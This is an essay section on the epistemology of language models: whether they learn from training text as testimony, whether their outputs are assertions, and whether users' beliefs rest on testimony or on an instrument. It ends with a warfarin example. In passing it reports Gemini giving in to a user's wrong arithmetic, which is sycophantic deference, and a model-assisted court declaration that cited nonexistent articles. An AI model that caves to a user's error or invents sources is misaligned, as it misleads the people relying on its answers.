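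Brandom and McDowell would probably want different things from a future model. People could arrange to meet part of Brandom's demand. They could build a system that keeps a record of its claims, carries its withdrawals into later conversations and loses customers when it is careless, and then treat it as committed to what it says. McDowell wouldn't accept that this made the system responsive to reasons. For him, it would have to be able to step back from its inclinations, including those its training gave it. The model that noted the usual advice to bake at 350°F and still settled on 450°F did this badly. Sokol and colleagues suggest checking whether a model also resists kinds of pressure it wasn't trained to resist, and defends claims it wasn't trained to defend. If it did, that would be some evidence of the capacity McDowell has in mind, whatever training had produced it, but it wouldn't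 show that the model was answerable to anyone.

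## Whether a language model can learn from testimony or give it

People learn things from language models every day, although nobody can yet hold a model to its claims from one week to the next. Most of those things came from people, since a model's training text consists largely of encyclopedias, textbooks, news reports and forum posts, in which people tell one another what they know or think they know. So a model might have learned from testimony, and might now be giving testimony to its users. It could also do one without the other. A printed book passes on what its author knew without having learned anything, and a hermit may learn from books and tell nobody.

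### Training as hearsay

McDowell holds that hearers can learn from a speaker who knows, provided they understand her and are responsible about whom they believe. He was writing about people, so applying these conditions to training a language model extends his view to a case he didn't discuss.

The people who wrote the text weren't addressing the network, but that probably doesn't matter. A tourist who overhears one resident telling another where the cathedral is can learn the location too. Understanding is a bigger problem, because a network starts training with random weights and understands nothing. If it understands English by the end, it learned English from the same sentences that would have to teach it facts, whereas the tourist already spoke the residents' language when he overheard them.

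A language model in training learns a language and many facts at the same time, as small children do, so its training resembles the case of McDowell's child, who hears that the dog is in the garden, much more than the tourist's. If a trained network has beliefs, McDowell could perhaps allow that some of them are the humbler kind of knowledge he thinks such a child absorbs, but not that the network has taken anyone's word for anything. He might not allow even the humbler knowledge, because the child, unlike the network, can also go and look at the dog.

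Some philosophers deny that training gives a network any understanding of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the community's text had the same statistical patterns as ours, a network trained on it would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that a network is sensitive to patterns in the text and not to its meaning. They also point out that a network has only one list of numbers for the name "Muhammad", although millions of people have that name.

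The second point overlooks that the network revises that list to fit the surrounding words, so the boxer and a neighbour with the same name soon have different lists. As for English*, the same weights could mean different things in different communities. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where people think and talk just as we do but the liquid in their rivers isn't H₂O. Their word "water" refers to something else, and nobody concludes that ours refers to nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this kind of answer because they think a network has no information that any of its tokens refer to things in the world. That may be true of some networks, but the one that learned the Othello board from lists of moves suggests that we can't assume it's true of all.

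The demand for responsibility is harder to meet. Patrizio imagines a man called Fred who believes everything anyone tells him, under any circumstances. Fred's beliefs are unjustified because he has no safeguard against false testimony. A language model in training looks a lot like Fred, since the algorithm adjusts its weights to make whatever comes next in the text more probable, whether or not it is true.

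But predicting a claim isn't the same as believing it. A network may learn that one sort of website denies the Moon landings and another sort describes them, and predict both correctly. Someone who knew who says what could be a very responsible hearer. Whether the network is one depends on how it gets from these predictions to its own answers. The experiment with the false cake recipe gives some reason to doubt that it does so responsibly, because a responsible hearer would have cared whether the documents cited real institutions, and this made almost no difference to the network.

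Developers take on some of the responsibility when they leave text they think worthless out of the training data and, later, reward correct answers. Parents do something similar when they choose a small child's books. The child may learn a lot from the books, but the good judgement is her parents'. By McDowell's standard, neither she nor a network in training is yet a responsible hearer.

### A document in the conversation

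A trained model comes closer to learning from testimony when a user gives it a document and asks about it. If the model can understand anything, it can understand the document. It can also report the author's claim without endorsing it, and it may notice that she works for the company whose product she is praising.

We can test whether a model reacts to signs of dishonesty or ignorance, as McDowell's responsible hearer would, by giving it two copies of a document that differ only in such a sign. Shapira and colleagues ran roughly this kind of experiment, although their work wasn't about McDowell, and got mixed results.

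Reacting correctly wouldn't be enough, though, since a spam filter reacts to signs of dishonesty and nobody thinks it is a responsible hearer. McDowell's hearer can see why a sign matters because he has some idea of what it is to speak one's mind and of how people come to be wrong. A language model can at least explain why a sales brochure is a poor guide to side effects. If that explanation also describes what led the model to discount the brochure, the model is much more like a hearer than the filter is. The model may forget the document when the conversation ends, but that doesn't rule out knowledge, since a person can know something for only an afternoon.

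### Informants and sources of information

A model must meet different conditions to give testimony than to learn from it. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the philosopher Edward Craig distinguishes informants, who tell us things, from sources of information, which we learn from by observing them. A colleague who comes in and says that it's raining is an informant. If she says nothing and we infer the rain from her dripping umbrella, she is only a source of information, and the umbrella alone would be equally good evidence. A person can be both at once, as when a witness says he was at home and his shaking hands show that he is frightened.

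Language models produce sentences, as both informants and talking clocks do. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that the models may be more like reliable clocks than like informants. He starts from Paul Grice's account of conversation, on which speakers cooperate by contributing what the conversation's purpose requires. They try to be informative, relevant and clear, and to say only what they know. Almotahari thinks this cooperation requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give the other person's goal its proper weight in deciding what to say, and to speak accordingly.

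Almotahari argues that discursive respect calls for respect in return, because anyone who accepts the benefit without reciprocating is freeloading. You owe a friend an explanation if you walk off while she is in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a model nothing if you close the browser while it is answering. He infers that the model had no discursive respect for you, and so wasn't cooperating. Since a successful human assertion passes on knowledge through cooperation, he concludes that present models can't assert anything. He allows that they may pass on knowledge in some other way, and suggests that animal signals may be a better comparison than clocks, which would put a user in something like the position of a bird that hears an alarm call.

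The argument's weak step is its inference from what we owe the model to what the model is doing. We might owe it nothing because it isn't doing its part, or because it can't be wronged even though it is. Almotahari suggests that we owe discursive respect only to creatures that disrespect can harm, for instance by making them feel small. But whether a speaker can be harmed in this way doesn't seem to affect what a hearer can learn about train times. He can reply that a state that creates no obligations isn't respect, however helpful it makes the speaker. That reply saves the argument but narrows its conclusion to the claim that human telling has a moral side that a model's output lacks. A user may still come to know something from the output.

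Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, thinks later training and hidden instructions may give models goals of a sort, so it is too convenient to dismiss them for having no intentions. He asks instead whether they care how others assess their contributions. When he disputed the product of two large numbers, Google's Gemini always gave in, even when he was clearly wrong, and ChatGPT offered to calculate it again. Neither behaved like a speaker with a stake in being right. This evidence is out of date, since some of the newer models that Basta and colleagues tested stood their ground much better. Their doing so doesn't prove that they care how others assess them.

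### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a stronger conclusion from Brandom's account of assertion. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To assert something is to act. The speaker commits herself to a claim and to defending it.
2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can act in this way.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
4. So a machine can't assert anything, and its outputs don't by themselves give anyone a reason for belief.

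On Brandom's view, a speaker's actions can show that she doesn't mean what she says, as when she announces that the house is on fire and stays in her chair. Sparrow and Flenady add that ChatGPT can't stop at a red light, which counts against its having the concept of red. This is a poor test, because a woman blind from birth can't see that the light is red either. A critic can also reject Brandom's account of assertion in favour of a thinner one that goes back to Robert Stalnaker. On that account, someone who asserts that the vase is red proposes that everyone in the conversation take this for granted. Making a proposal is still an action, but it doesn't require the speaker to promise to defend the claim.

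The word "responsible" is more of a problem, because Brandom uses it differently from Sparrow and Flenady. He mainly means that others may ask a speaker for reasons and that she loses her entitlement to the claim if she has none. Sparrow and Flenady mean moral responsibility, which requires that we can conceive of the agent as feeling remorse and deserving punishment. But Ben can withdraw his claim about the vase without remorse, and his colleagues can stop relying on him without punishing him. Sparrow and Flenady answer that people do criticise one another for careless claims, feel ashamed of their own, and sometimes lose their jobs over them. This is true, but these reactions may only be how people enforce the practice of making claims, rather than what makes someone's words a claim.

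Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't be responsible because machines lack expressive faces and bodies. We tell remorse from annoyance at the consequences from someone's face and voice, and they think the distinction would be meaningless for something like a filing cabinet. One could object that a company has no face, yet courts fine companies and customers hold them to their promises. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that there are people behind a company. They also don't insist on their explanation, since their argument needs only the widely shared view that machines aren't moral agents. A better objection is to accept that view and argue that a machine with a lasting record of its claims could still be answerable in Brandom's sense.

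Even if a machine can't assert anything, its outputs may still give us reason to believe things. A thermometer asserts nothing, but its reading is a good reason to believe that it's cold. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a parrot's squawk can be evidence of something red, and that a person may watch a machine over time, find that its outputs track something, and form beliefs on that basis. They therefore overstate their case when they write that the outputs are "evidentially worthless" without a human to vouch for them.

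They do show that the reason is of a different kind. Anna can refer a challenge about the vase to Ben, but if she had relied on a parrot, she would have to defend its reliability herself, which Sparrow and Flenady call vouching. An engineer, manufacturer or regulator who has sound judgement and has seen a machine perform reliably over time can vouch for it without understanding every detail of how it works. But she can't defend one of its outputs by replying that the machine said so. In terms Sparrow and Flenady take from McDowell, that reply would be an excuse, not a justification.

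*Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), an article by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a case in which the excuse failed. To defend a state law in court, Minnesota's attorney general submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor, on the dangers of AI. Hancock had drafted it with help from a language model, and it cited two articles that didn't exist and misattributed a third. The court excluded his testimony and reminded the lawyers that they had a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for the accuracy of what they filed.

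Sparrow and Flenady worry about people in a worse position than Hancock, who could have looked up the articles. A doctor whose hospital requires her to follow a program's advice may be unable to check it. If her colleagues still hold her responsible for the program's claims, they may be treating her unjustly.

### Speaking for someone else

Other philosophers think machines can assert, or at least do something very similar. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer produces the same words. Passengers use both in the same way and learn the departure time from either. Freiman and Miller call what the computer does "quasi-assertion", to mark some remaining differences. Two of these have shrunk since 2020, as language models can now be playful and easily switch to subjects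 their programmers hadn't prepared for, which Freiman and Miller thought machines couldn't do.

Elizabeth Fricker, whom they quote, calls such announcements "fake testimony", but she agrees that passengers lose nothing by discovering that a computer makes them, because the announcements still relay what is known. That is convincing for an airport, because the airline's staff know when the plane leaves. A language model has no comparable staff supplying each answer. Some of the people who wrote its training text knew what they were talking about and others didn't, and the model may combine their sentences into a claim that nobody has made.

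On another view, which draws on Philip Nickel's work on artificial speech, a machine is a proxy that asserts things on somebody's behalf. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, objects that in most conversations with a chatbot nobody can identify the person or company responsible for the content. This depends on the chatbot. If a bank puts one on its website to tell customers about its charges, the bank is the obvious candidate. It is much less plausible that the company behind a general-purpose model is asserting everything the model writes about bats.

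Sambrotta prefers to say that models simulate assertions and their users join in a kind of make-believe. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold a similar view, compare a model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. Suppose someone asks a model whether any mammals can fly, and the answer mentions bats. She takes "bat" to refer to the animal, not to sports equipment, because the answer helps her only if she reads it that way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she can gain knowledge this way, though not from testimony, and they leave open how.

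Pretence can't be the whole explanation. If an ant happened to trace a true sentence about bats, a reader who believed it wouldn't know it was true. The model's answer is worth more than the ant's trail because the model is right about bats much more often than an ant would be, which is a reason to compare the model with an instrument.

### Belief based on an instrument

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls a belief instrument-based if somebody forms it by relying on an instrument's read-out. In *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* (2012), he argues that this differs from believing a person. When a belief rests on testimony, we should assess the whole process that produced it, including the part in the speaker's mind. If two people listen equally carefully, one to an expert and the other to a liar who says something true by mistake, the first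 will have the better-justified belief. When a belief rests on a clock, Goldberg thinks we should assess the user's own process, because it makes no sense to criticise a clock for reasoning badly.

By contrast, Ernest Sosa treats testimony as a kind of instrumental knowledge, because we rely on both people and devices to indicate the truth. Freiman and Miller object that people say many false things, so if testimony gave us knowledge only because it was generally reliable, it would give us none. This inference is hasty, since some people are reliable about some things. Freiman and Miller make a better point about how people find out that an instrument is reliable. Early thermometers that agreed at 0°C and 100°C gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists adjusted them until they agreed as well as possible, then used the best ones to develop the next generation. Users can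 compare language models in the same way, but models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are reliable.

In a later article, *Epistemically engineered environments*, Goldberg (2017) argues that someone who relies on an instrument also depends on the people who design and make it, and that established practices entitle her to expect it to be reliable and easy to interpret. Most philosophers would compare the stuck thermometer with Bertrand Russell's example of a man who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Goldberg suggests that if we are entitled to expect people to look after their clocks, somebody has let the man down and his belief isn't justified after all.

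No comparable practice exists yet for general-purpose language models. The maker of a bathroom scale designs it only to weigh people. A language model will answer questions about almost anything, and its maker typically warns users that it can make mistakes but does not say on which subjects.

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, doubts that theories of instruments fit conversational AI. These theories were designed for devices like fuel gauges and green lights, and they assess the device and the user's senses but not the content of a sentence. He proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for cases where the source isn't human but the user believes what its words mean. Language models differ from gauges here, because the same model may be excellent on one question and hopeless on the next. But the new category still leaves open what would justify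 such a belief.

### A drug interaction

Suppose Anna takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots. She has a headache and asks a language model whether she can take ibuprofen. It answers that she should speak to a doctor or pharmacist first, because taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The answer is true, and she believes it.

If the answer is testimony of the kind McDowell describes, Anna only has to understand it and be alert to signs that something is wrong. She should be more alert than usual because her health is at stake, but she doesn't need to know how often the model is right. The model, however, has to know about the bleeding and be telling her about it. Fricker's remark about airports suggests a weaker condition, that the answer relays what pharmacologists know. Sparrow and Flenady would want some person or institution to have vouched for the model on questions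 like this.

If the answer is an instrument reading, the model needn't know or mean anything, but Anna generally needs more. Freiman sets out three accounts of what that might be. Keith Lehrer requires her to have good grounds for trusting the instrument and to be able to answer objections, such as that language models invent things. Sosa thinks she can build up grounds by using it and finding it right. That works for recipes, but people seldom find out whether an answer about drugs was correct, and a model's success with recipes is a poor guide to its accuracy about drugs. Alan Millar requires her to be able to recognise what an indicator shows. A driver can do this with a fuel gauge because the fuel causes the reading. But an invented drug interaction looks the same on the screen as a real one, so looking at the answer won't help Anna much.

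Test results would help, if they covered questions like hers. Suppose researchers tried the model on 1,000 pairs of drugs, 100 of which were dangerous together. It warned against 95 of the dangerous pairs and 45 of the 900 safe ones. It was therefore right about 95% of the pairs, but its two answers aren't equally trustworthy:

| | Model warns | Model gives the all-clear |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous pair | 95 | 5 |
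| Safe pair | 45 | 855 |
| Share of these answers that are right | 68% | 99.4% |

With these figures, Anna probably wouldn't know from a warning alone that the drugs interact, though she would be foolish to ignore it. An all-clear would be right far more often, but one in 172 would be wrong, and that mistake could kill someone.

Asking the model whether it is reliable cannot replace such tests. According to ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*, a New York judge asked Microsoft's Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court. It replied that calculations for legal matters had to meet strict standards. The reply was sensible but gave no information about how often Copilot's calculations were right.

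Anna can know about the bleeding in one of these two ways without knowing about it in the other. If the model has knowledge and she has never heard of any tests, she may know from its testimony, though Lehrer wouldn't accept that she knows from an instrument. If the model has no beliefs but she has good evidence that its warnings about warfarin are nearly always right, she can know from the instrument but not from testimony. She can get that evidence without first settling whether language models have beliefs. She can also ask the model for a link to the leaflet that comes with her warfarin. The people who wrote the leaflet know about the interaction, and the manufacturer is responsible for what they wrote, so once she has read it she can know about the bleeding from them, whatever the model knows.
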